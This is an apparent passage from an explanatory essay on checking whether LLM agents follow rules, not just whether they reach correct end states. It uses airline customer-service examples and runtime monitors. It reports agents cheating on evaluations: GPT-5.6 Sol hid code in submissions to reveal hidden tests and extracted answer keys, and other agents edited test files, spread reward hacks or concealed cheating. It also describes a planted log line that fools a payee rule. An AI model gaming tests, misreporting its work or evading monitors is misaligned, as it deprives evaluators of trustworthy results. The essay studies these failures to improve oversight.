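| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43% | 0.83 / 40% | 0.80 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 56% | 0.87 / 79% | 0.53 / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 99% | 0.90 / 84% | 0.94 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.74 / 64% |
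| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 83% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.72 / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez report that it also raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, but the average rose only because of large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy fell for the other five models, and it fell for all seven under soft-block.

Some of the lost accuracy presumably comes from blocking calls that did no damage. The rules come from a single correct trace, so they can also reject harmless alternatives, such as making several independent calls in one step. Unaided, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right while passing only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls because of this risk. The airline's identity rule is much less restrictive because it constrains only one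 dangerous action.

Stopping a run can also do harm. If a gate ends it after the agent has cancelled R1 but before the agent pays the refund, the customer has neither the flight nor the money.

### Did the answer come from the tools?

In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez tested whether agents answer from what they have read or from memory. They wrote 160 questions about 16 Python projects, each asking which file defines a particular function or class. The agents could list directories and open files. The rule was

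∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

Here ent(a) is the set of file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those that appeared in files the agent had opened. An answer that satisfies the rule is "grounded".

In one run, an agent looked through the folders of the requests library, opened src/requests/api.py and gave that path as its answer, which was correct and grounded. In another, an agent listed three folders of matplotlib, opened nothing, and named a file that didn't contain the function.

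Correct answers were rarely grounded. With the default instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-31B 48.8%, but none of those answers was grounded. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right in only 10.9% of its runs, and just under a third of those correct answers were grounded. An outcome check that compared the answer with the right path would have passed every correct answer, grounded or not.

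This doesn't mean that the larger models answered everything from memory, because the rule ignores directory listings. An agent that sees a file called api.py in a listing and correctly guesses that it holds the function counts as ungrounded. Accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, as we'd expect if the models remembered the popular ones from training, but the projects also differed in size and complexity.

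The rule also counts an answer as grounded if it contains no identifiers, as in "I don't know." Under stricter instructions to answer only from files the agents had read, the grounded share for Gemma-4-31B rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the additional grounded answers were refusals. A language model that judged whether the trace supported each answer accepted 6.4% of all answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%.

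### Contracts with an assumption

An agent can also break a rule because something else failed first. If the airline's identity service is down, the agent can't check anybody. Eiffel's contracts deal with this by separating the caller's duties from the routine's, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do the same for agents. In their system, ContrAgent, a contract has an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G that the agent owes if A holds. Both are temporal formulas. During a run, each contract has one of three verdicts:

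- Idle means that the assumption has failed for good.
- Fail means that the agent has violated the guarantee for good, and the assumption hasn't failed for good.
- Active means that neither has happened yet.

For the airline, A could be "the identity service never returns an error" and G could be the identity rule. The contract stays active throughout Run A and fails at the first step of Run D. During an outage, the contract goes idle, so an evaluator doesn't blame the agent. But an outage shouldn't let the agent cancel flights for people whose identity it hasn't checked, so when ContrAgent acts as a gate, it blocks if either the assumption or the guarantee fails.

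A contract can be "active" while the agent still has obligations to meet. If the guarantee is that a confirmation eventually follows every refund, the contract stays active while the confirmation is outstanding. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligations, and the verdict becomes "fail" if the agent still doesn't meet them. Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety guarantees, a check of the finished trace reports a failure exactly when some prefix had already failed, provided the assumption held. For these guarantees, an audit after the run therefore agrees with a gate that monitored it. Open-ended duties like the confirmation need the check at the end.

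They tested the gate on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service settings with explicit written procedures. In some tasks the procedure permits what the customer wants, and in others it forbids it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
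| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The gate barely reduced task completion here, unlike in most of the AgentLTL runs. One likely reason is that its rules restrict particular actions instead of prescribing the whole path. Another is that its refusals can include the missing step, for example "call check_policy first". The models and tasks differed, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

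In the university setting, ContrAgent scored only 83% on forbidden tasks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to SOPBench's outcome-based scoring, which can't distinguish a permitted change the agent made from the forbidden one.

### If the log is part of the state

An end-state check can expose Run D if the database keeps a log of the agent's actions. A critic could therefore object that the distinction between outcomes and paths is artificial, since a script that reads that log is by definition an outcome check.

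The objection is correct, and programmers have long used the idea behind it. A history variable is an extra variable that records what has happened without affecting what the program does. Let h start empty, and after each action a let

h := h followed by a

The state is now the pair (s, h). The final value of h contains every action in order, so any rule about the actions in a finished run becomes a test on the last state. Observations can be added to h in the same way.

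A full log isn't always necessary. For the identity rule, two flags are enough:

```
when an identity check succeeds:    verified := true
when the agent cancels a booking:   if not verified then early := true
```

Run A ends with "verified" true and "early" false, while Run D ends with both true. Together the flags hold the same information as the three-state monitor, so a monitor's memory is a compact history variable.

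He et al. use this technique to prove properties of an agent's plan before the agent acts. In their system, the agent first writes a plan in a small programming language. The verifier adds a step counter and a log of calls, used only in the proof. It then turns each path rule into a condition on that log at the plan's final states, and Dafny tries to prove the condition for every route through the plan. The written plan gives the verifier some of the program text that Hoare's method requires and that agents normally lack. But the agent may not follow its plan, so the system also checks each call as it happens.

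So what an outcome check can decide depends on what the record contains. Ferrando states the exact condition. Let obs(τ) be what the checker sees of a trace τ, and b(τ) the right answer for that trace. A checker that always gives the right answer exists if and only if, for all possible traces τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

The first and last states of the database don't meet this condition for the identity rule, because Runs A and D start in the same state and end in the same state. A log of how often the agent called each tool doesn't meet it either, because both runs contain one check, one cancellation and one refund. A log that records the order of the calls is enough.

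A script that reads the log after the run can only report that the agent cancelled too early, while a gate can prevent the early cancellation.

### Whether the record can be trusted

Keeping the agent from editing the log isn't enough to make it reliable, because outsiders may be able to influence it too.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. One of their rules allowed the agent to send money only to a payee already in the account data. To each trace that the rule had flagged, they then added one line that was formatted like a directory entry and named the attacker. The rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of 403 flagged banking runs. A similar rule about email recipients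 failed in 99% of 203 runs.

The remedy was to trust a name only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. With this change, the planted line never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who can tamper with the lookup tool could still get through.

The way a run is logged can also change the verdict. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that acquires a resource and then hands the work to a second agent, under a rule that the resource must be released before it is acquired again. One log records the first agent's release before the second agent starts, and another records it after the second agent has finished. Only the first log satisfies the rule, although both describe the same run.

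### What a monitor still misses

A monitor cannot detect events that nobody recorded. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules that require approval before a dangerous action such as deleting data or moving money. But AgentDojo gives the user only one message, at the start, so the user cannot approve what the agent later proposes, and none of its 6,899 runs contains an explicit approval. The rules therefore flagged every action of a dangerous type. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of runs with no attack. In τ-bench, a simulated customer can reply, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything.

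A monitor also can't enforce rules that nobody wrote. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. If the only rule is about replying to emails, the run satisfies it. The airline could reduce this risk by allowing only the types of action on a list, but the list is likely to omit some useful actions too.

Missing rules mattered more than misread events when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which an agent had done something forbidden. Their contracts caught 75.1% of these runs. Correcting the most influential misreading, of whether the forbidden action had succeeded, would have raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to rules missing from the contracts.

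Even a complete and trustworthy log wouldn't expose Run G, because its trace is the same as Run A's. The airline would need at least one more run to test whether the agent would have behaved differently with nobody reading the log, because that depends on a hyperproperty, a rule about several traces taken together.

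## How often passing runs break the rules

If runs like Run D were rare, the airline could keep its outcome check and deal with the occasional complaint. Two groups have tested this on customer-service agents. They took runs that had passed an outcome check and compared the traces with written rules. Depending on the model and the method, between 27% and 83% of the passing runs broke at least one rule. But the rules range from "charge only what the customer agreed to" to "don't make subjective comments", so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which rules were broken.

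### Six tests on top of the outcome check

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench, four times each. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, keeps the benchmark's own verdict and adds tests of the trace. Four of these concern integrity, and each compares two parts of the record:

| Test | What it compares | A failure from the airline runs |
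| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | Cancelling a ticket for a reason the policy doesn't accept |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules with the rules | Telling a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does with the calls it makes | Agreeing to transfer a customer and never making the call |
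| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reports with what its tools returned | Giving a departure time of 5 pm when the tool returned 23:00 |

Two further tests cover the conversation, checking whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question or explained why not. Each test gives a score of 0 or 1, and Cao and colleagues multiply all six scores by τ-bench's result, so failing any one test turns a pass into a fail. They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails at least one of the six tests a corrupt success.

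GPT-5 also acted as the judge. For each run, it received the policy, the expected answer and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where anything went wrong. In the table, a "clean" pass is one that also passes all six tests.

| Model and domain | Passes | Clean passes | Share of passes with a violation | Tasks passed in all four trials | Passed cleanly in all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
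| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral passes more often than Kimi, but Kimi more often passes without breaking any rules. A shop that chose between them on success rates alone would pick Mistral, the model that breaks more rules.

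The last two columns show pass^4, and they fall so steeply because one violation in four trials fails the task. GPT-5 passed 92% of the shop tasks at least once in four trials, and 87% at least once without a violation. So it could do nearly all of these tasks within the rules, but didn't do so reliably. Mistral's figures are 84% and 36%, so on most shop tasks it didn't pass without a violation in any of the four trials.

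Some of these runs would have cost somebody money. In one, a customer asked Mistral's agent to upgrade a basic-economy ticket. The agent quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the new fares, and the customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card. In its next call, the agent charged $209, which was the real price, so the final database matched τ-bench's expected state.

In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The database didn't change, which was the expected result, but the colleague might have paid her compensation meant for Gold members.

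Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. A run can contain several errors, and their tallies for the 131 runs add up to 178 errors. In 95 of these, the agent misstated a rule or a fact. Another 50 were policy breaches, including offers of compensation that the policy didn't allow. A gate on the airline's tools would miss most of the misstatements, because it checks tool calls, not what the agent tells the customer.

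### An airline run with three kinds of violation

The 83% comes from AgentPex, the tool that *Willful Disobedience* presents. AgentPex uses a language model (GPT-5 mini) to turn an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into a list of rules and check a trace against them. Its developers ran it on 424 traces from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score in 58 of its traces, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

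The paper's main example is an airline run. A customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects she booked some by mistake. The agent looks up all seven, tells her which days have more than one flight, and asks whether she wants to cancel any. She names two, and the agent cancels them. The database records both cancellations and the refunds, so τ²-bench gives the run a perfect score.

AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, for three reasons:

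- The agent made remarks of opinion, such as telling Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The airline's instructions forbid subjective comments.
- Four times, it sent her text in the same message as a tool call. The instructions forbid this too.
- After the cancellations, it didn't look up the reservations again to confirm that they had gone through.

None of this harmed Sophia, and she might have liked the remark about her itinerary. The rule about text and tool calls presumably exists for the software that handles the messages, and that software worked here. The third reason isn't a breach of the airline's instructions, because the second lookup comes from a plan that AgentPex has its model predict for each task. A second lookup would be sensible if the cancellation tool can fail without reporting an error, but in that case the airline should write the rule down.

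Sophia's run and Run D count the same in a tally of runs with at least one violation. The rule about text and tool calls accounts for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude's traces. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. If the airline didn't care about this rule, Claude's 83% could fall a long way, depending on how the other 274 violations are spread over the runs.

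Long lists of rules also raise such counts. For the airline, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. If an agent followed each of these 104 rules in 99% of its runs, and violations were independent, it would follow all of them in only 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35%, of its runs. The other 65% would count as violating runs.

### Which violations matter

A violation that did no harm in one run can still matter, because many rules exist to prevent harm in other runs. The τ²-bench instructions require agents to use a calculator tool, and Claude skipped it 11 times. In one case it correctly wrote that $248 and $259 make $507. The AgentPex developers ask whether such disobedience is a bug or a feature, since the agent saved a step and got the right answer. But in one of the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues read, Mistral told a customer that the total was $282 when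 the tool results implied $542. A rule that prevents such errors is worth having even if it sometimes adds an unnecessary step.

The identity check works the same way. The customer in Run D was genuine, but the airline requires the check because, in rare runs, the person asking is a stranger.

So it helps to ask what would happen, over many runs, if agents ignored each rule. Ignoring the identity rule could let strangers cancel other people's flights, while ignoring the rule on subjective comments would give some customers slightly chattier replies. The airline can sort its rules this way before it sees any results, then report the two kinds separately.

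An average over all the rules can hide serious violations. Of the three models AgentPex evaluated, o4-mini had the highest overall score (62.9, against 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 57.6 for Claude) and by far the highest score for following the required order of steps. But it was also the only one that changed customers' accounts without the required authentication, which it did seven times. For the airline, those seven violations should matter more than Claude's 449 badly timed messages.

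Procedure-Aware Evaluation has a similar problem, though it doesn't average, because any failure disqualifies a run. One of Kimi's violations was telling a customer that basic-economy tickets can't be changed, without mentioning that the customer could pay to upgrade the cabin. This counts as much as charging someone three times the agreed amount. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without such weighting, their figures measure how often passing runs contain any violation, but not how often they contain one that an airline would act on.

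### How far to trust the judge

Of the 131 flagged runs, 124 were confirmed, so false alarms explain little of the result. Removing them lowers GPT-5's rate on the airline tasks from 27% to 25%, and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%. In a random sample of 150 of the judge's other findings, 134 were confirmed, a slightly lower share.

The benchmark itself caused a few of the remaining violations. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed a request and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the call it had promised. This accounts for 4 of the 14 airline runs in which Mistral failed the execution consistency test.

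These reviews cover only what the judge flagged, so they don't measure how many violations it missed, and the true rates could be higher than the published ones. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, part of its lead over the other two models comes from these missed violations, and reading the flagged runs wouldn't reveal this.

There is less evidence that AgentPex's judge is accurate. Reviewers checked 13 of its flags, all for rules about replies, and found no false alarms. With a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 21%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The reviewers also compared ten extracted rules with the original instructions. Nine were accurate, and the tenth had lost a condition. An error like that is worrying because the judge can then consistently report correct behavior as a violation. AgentPex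 can also file one instruction under two headings and penalize a run twice for the same act.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks where they could easily cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. It found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting this in unambiguous cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. However, the disputes over severity and sensible rules are mostly about ambiguous cases.

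Evaluators can sometimes do without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into a set of command-line tasks, so that a program can tell whether the agent took one. This is more reliable than a judge for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others. Asking the agent afterwards isn't a good alternative, because the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models don't consistently admit to cheating.

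### The case for scoring only outcomes

An airline might reasonably decide to score only outcomes, because many rules don't matter, judges make mistakes, and people will soon stop reading the reports of a tool that flags four out of five good runs. The AgentPex developers share this last worry. Evaluating a trace costs them only about two cents, but somebody still has to read the findings.

Breaking rules is also a weak sign that a run failed the outcome check. When one failed and one passing τ²-bench run are picked at random, the failed run has the lower AgentPex score for replies about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

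The most attractive argument for outcome checks is that they leave agents room to find better solutions. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole in τ²-bench. The benchmark's airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but it lets customers pay for a higher cabin and allows changes to tickets in the higher cabins. One of the model's solutions was to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight.

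In this example, though, an outcome check rejected a run that a check of the stated rules would have accepted. The database didn't match the one expected state, but the policy allows each step. (This is also the exception that Kimi lost marks for not mentioning.) The airline may well want to close the loophole, but it would have to change the policy to do so. Rules that forbid a few specific acts leave agents plenty of room to find new approaches, as long as nobody also penalizes every departure from a predicted plan.

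The weak link between following the rules and getting the right outcome isn't surprising either, if the important rules guard against rare events. For example, an agent that never checks identity will get nearly every outcome right in a test where every simulated customer is who they claim to be.

Even someone who cares only about what an agent can achieve has to forbid some methods. Finding the answer key to a programming test is not a better way to program, so if passes obtained that way count, the score measures something other than programming ability.

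### One model, three capability estimates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

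METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

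The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

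Counting passing runs that broke the rules as failures understates the model's skill at software engineering if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures the ability to pass by any available means rather than that skill, though this might interest someone who runs a test server.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval runs to more than a year. It may also bias the estimate upward, because if a model cheats mainly when it's stuck, the remaining runs are the ones it found easier.

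Better-written tasks would help with some of this, since METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this by having 22 models each attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. An audit covered all 1,518 traces. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

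It's debatable whether all of this broke a stated rule, because the ordinary prompt had no instruction against cheating. The strictest prompt removed that doubt by listing the prohibited behaviors and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate then fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but eight models still passed some runs by cheating, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Stating the rule therefore prevented most of the cheating but didn't make the outcome check safe to rely on.

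The opposite kind of instruction may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. If a company's agents can read each other's accepted work, one false pass might therefore lead to many more.

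### Cheating rates in late 2026

Some newer models break the rules much less often. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of agent runs on ordinary tasks that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

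The spread between models is much wider than in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of 13 models, where rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the difference must come from the tasks and definitions. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary along the way as well as tampering with the scorer. One of its scenarios is closer to Run C than to stealing an answer key. An agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

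The gap between Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 27% doesn't show that the problem of passing runs that break rules has nearly gone away, because the two rates count different things. Gray Swan counts cheating, while Cao and colleagues also count a wrong statement about baggage allowances. A low rate is also harder to interpret than a high one. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it, but warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

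Gray Swan's rates also cover all runs, while an evaluator who has only a pass wants to know the rate among passing runs. If an agent had Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% and passed half of its runs, the share of its passes that involved cheating could be anywhere from 0%, if no run with cheating passed, to 16%, if all of them did.

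## Success by coincidence

Run E breaks none of the airline's written rules, but the agent never looks up which booking is the Boston flight, so it cancels the right one only by luck. The airline could require a lookup, but an agent could still ignore the result and guess.

A coincidental success occurs when a faulty process produces a correct end state but would have failed under slightly different conditions. Software testers call a similar idea coincidental correctness. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a program that executes a defect and still produces the correct output. Its example is a function that should return the middle one of three numbers, x, y and z. In one line, the programmer wrote y instead of x. Given 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. Given 3, 3 and 5, it executes the same faulty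 line but returns the correct answer because x and y are equal.

### How a fault stays hidden

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, describe a model, developed by Voas, for predicting how easily a fault can escape testing. A fault causes a wrong output only if three things happen:

1. The program executes the faulty line.
2. The faulty line puts a wrong value into the program's state.
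3. The wrong value affects the output.

With 3, 3 and 5, the faulty line runs but the state stays correct. In a short function from Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, the state does go wrong, but the error can disappear before the function ends:

```
x = 3 * x                  (should be x = 2 + x)
if x > 0:    x = x % 4     (the remainder after dividing by 4)
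else:        x = x + 1
return x
```

Given 5, the function computes 15 instead of 7, but its output is correct because both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Given 4, it computes 12 instead of 6 and returns 0 instead of 2. For a positive x, the wrong value 3x and the right value x + 2 differ by 2x − 2, which is divisible by 4 exactly when x is odd. A tester who tried only 1, 3, 5 and 7 would therefore find nothing wrong.

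The chance that a test exposes a fault is the product of three probabilities. Suppose that half of all tests execute the faulty line, that 20% of those executions corrupt the state, and that 10% of the corrupted states affect the output. Then each test fails with probability

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

and the probability that the faulty program passes 100 independent tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even 300 passes would occur about 5% of the time, in line with the rule of three.

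Voas and Miller estimate each probability by experiment, without needing to know the right output. They count how often random inputs reach a line, how often a deliberate change to that line alters the program's state, and how often overwriting a variable with a random value alters the output.

Such estimates can make a clean test record more informative. If a fault at any line would make at least 10% of tests fail, it has less than a 1% chance of going undetected in 44 tests. Voas and Miller call the approach experimental because they didn't know whether real programs could be written so that faults show up this easily. The estimates also depend on how the tester chooses inputs. For example, the function above never fails if all the inputs are positive odd numbers.

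The same thing can happen in an agent's run. Suppose an agent misreads the $120 fare as $210, but the refund tool pays the recorded price instead of the agent's figure. The end state is correct despite the agent's error. Run E is different because the agent guessed correctly, so it never had a wrong value.

### How common it is in ordinary software

Abou Assi and colleagues measured coincidental correctness in Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java projects. For each bug, they added code that reported when a test reached the defect and when the defect corrupted the program's state. They then ran the developers' own tests. The table covers the tests that entered the part of the program containing the bug:

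| What happened | Tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test didn't reach the defect | 27,642 | 23.0% |
| The test reached the defect, but the state stayed correct | 56,274 | 46.8% |
| The defect corrupted the state, but the test passed | 35,466 | 29.5% |
| The test failed | 930 | 0.8% |

Only 1% of the tests that reached a defect failed. Most of the tests come from one project, the Closure compiler, and without it the share is about 6%. Developers presumably catch most bugs that break many tests before they get into a bug collection like this one, so these rates may not apply to faults in general.

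Coincidental correctness was more common in tests that covered more of the program, though the researchers say this trend was not very strong. Closure's tests call 734 methods on average, and 89 tests passed with a corrupted state for every one that failed. Across all six projects, the ratio was 38 to 1. A longer path from the defect to the output gives the program more chances to cancel the error, for example by taking a remainder.

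Jahangirova and colleagues got a very different result using the same collection. They generated new tests and compared the state of each faulty program with that of its fixed version. In 258,372 runs of individual methods, a corrupted state never disappeared before the method returned. When they ran the whole Closure compiler, the corruption did not reach the output in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), and 41 of those 60 involved a single bug.

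The difference probably arises because Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method, while a developer's test checks only the values its author chose. *Ripples of a Mutation*, a study of more than 43,000 deliberate code changes, also found that corruption often spreads without making a test fail. A more complete postcondition could therefore catch some coincidental passes. But agent runs are more like runs of the whole compiler, with many steps between an early mistake and the end state. For tests of whole systems, Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps.

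### Repeating a test and changing its conditions

If the agent in Run E picks a booking at random, it passes half the time, so ten repetitions of the task have a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure. The failed runs also help identify suspicious passes. In *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness*, Feyzi and Parsa (2018) look for passing tests whose execution paths resemble those of failing ones, and treat their "pass" labels as mistakes. If the runs that cancel R2 all skip the lookup, the airline should also distrust passing runs that skip it, even though the agent cancelled the right flight.

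If the agent always picks the first booking on the list, and the test always lists R1 first, it passes every time. Three hundred repetitions reveal no more than one, and the outcome check exposes the habit only when the evaluator changes the order. The table shows the pass rates for four ways of choosing:

| How the agent chooses | R1 is first on the list | R2 is first on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
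| Looks up both bookings | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first booking | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the lower number | 100% | 100% |

Changing the order doesn't expose the agent that picks the lower number, so the evaluator has to give the Boston flight the higher number. The evaluator also needs to report the two columns separately, because the random picker and the first-booking picker both average 50%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, makes the same point about agents that look indifferent between two products.

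Real agents do favor particular positions. In that study, they chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rising to about 65% when there was little else to go on. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two models strongly preferred the first of two tools with identical descriptions, by a margin of 72 percentage points. For one of them, the order made no difference when a coverage limit determined which tool could do the job. This suggests that position often works as a tie-breaker, and an agent that skips the lookup leaves itself with a tie to break. (In SABENCH's ambiguous requests, no lookup could have settled the choice, so the agent had to ask.)

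The effect of position varies a lot between models and settings. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found most models nearly neutral about position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time under some conditions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position had no statistically significant effect on their position bias. Most of these experiments offered several acceptable choices and used models that newer ones have replaced, so they don't show how often current agents cancel the wrong booking.

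An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between new conditions and repetitions. Suppose there are m randomly chosen conditions with k runs of each. The variance of the measured pass rate is

B/m + W/(mk)

where B is the variance of the true pass rate between conditions and W is the average variance within a condition. Since the budget fixes the total number of runs, mk, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when every run has a new condition. For an agent that always picks the first booking, W is 0 and all the variance is between conditions.

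An evaluator who wants an average pass rate should vary the conditions as much as possible. Repeating the same task is useful for checking whether an agent can do it every time, which pass^k measures, and for finding out why runs fail. Mixed results on an identical task are probably due to chance, but if the agent always passes with one list and always fails with another, the list is probably the cause.

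In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. It passed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) after changes such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. With so few tasks and an old model, the exact figures matter less than the fact that repeating only the original wording would have missed the drop.

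### Metamorphic testing

Testing under new conditions usually requires new right answers, which can be hard to get. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without always knowing the right answer. The tester starts from a test the program has passed, assumes the program still has a fault, and uses the result to design further tests.

One of their programs searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It checks the middle number and then continues in the left or right half, but a mistake makes it skip the first number of the right half. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6. The next tests search for its neighbors, 18 and 40, at positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither.

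In other cases, the tester checks a relation between two outputs. Chen and colleagues describe a fault that makes a shortest-route program replace a known distance with the latest one, even if the latest is longer. Suppose two-way roads connect A and B (1 km), B and C (5 km), and A and C (3 km). Going from A to C, the faulty program first records the direct distance of 3 km, then replaces it with the 6 km distance through B. Going from C to A, it returns 3 km. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the right distance.

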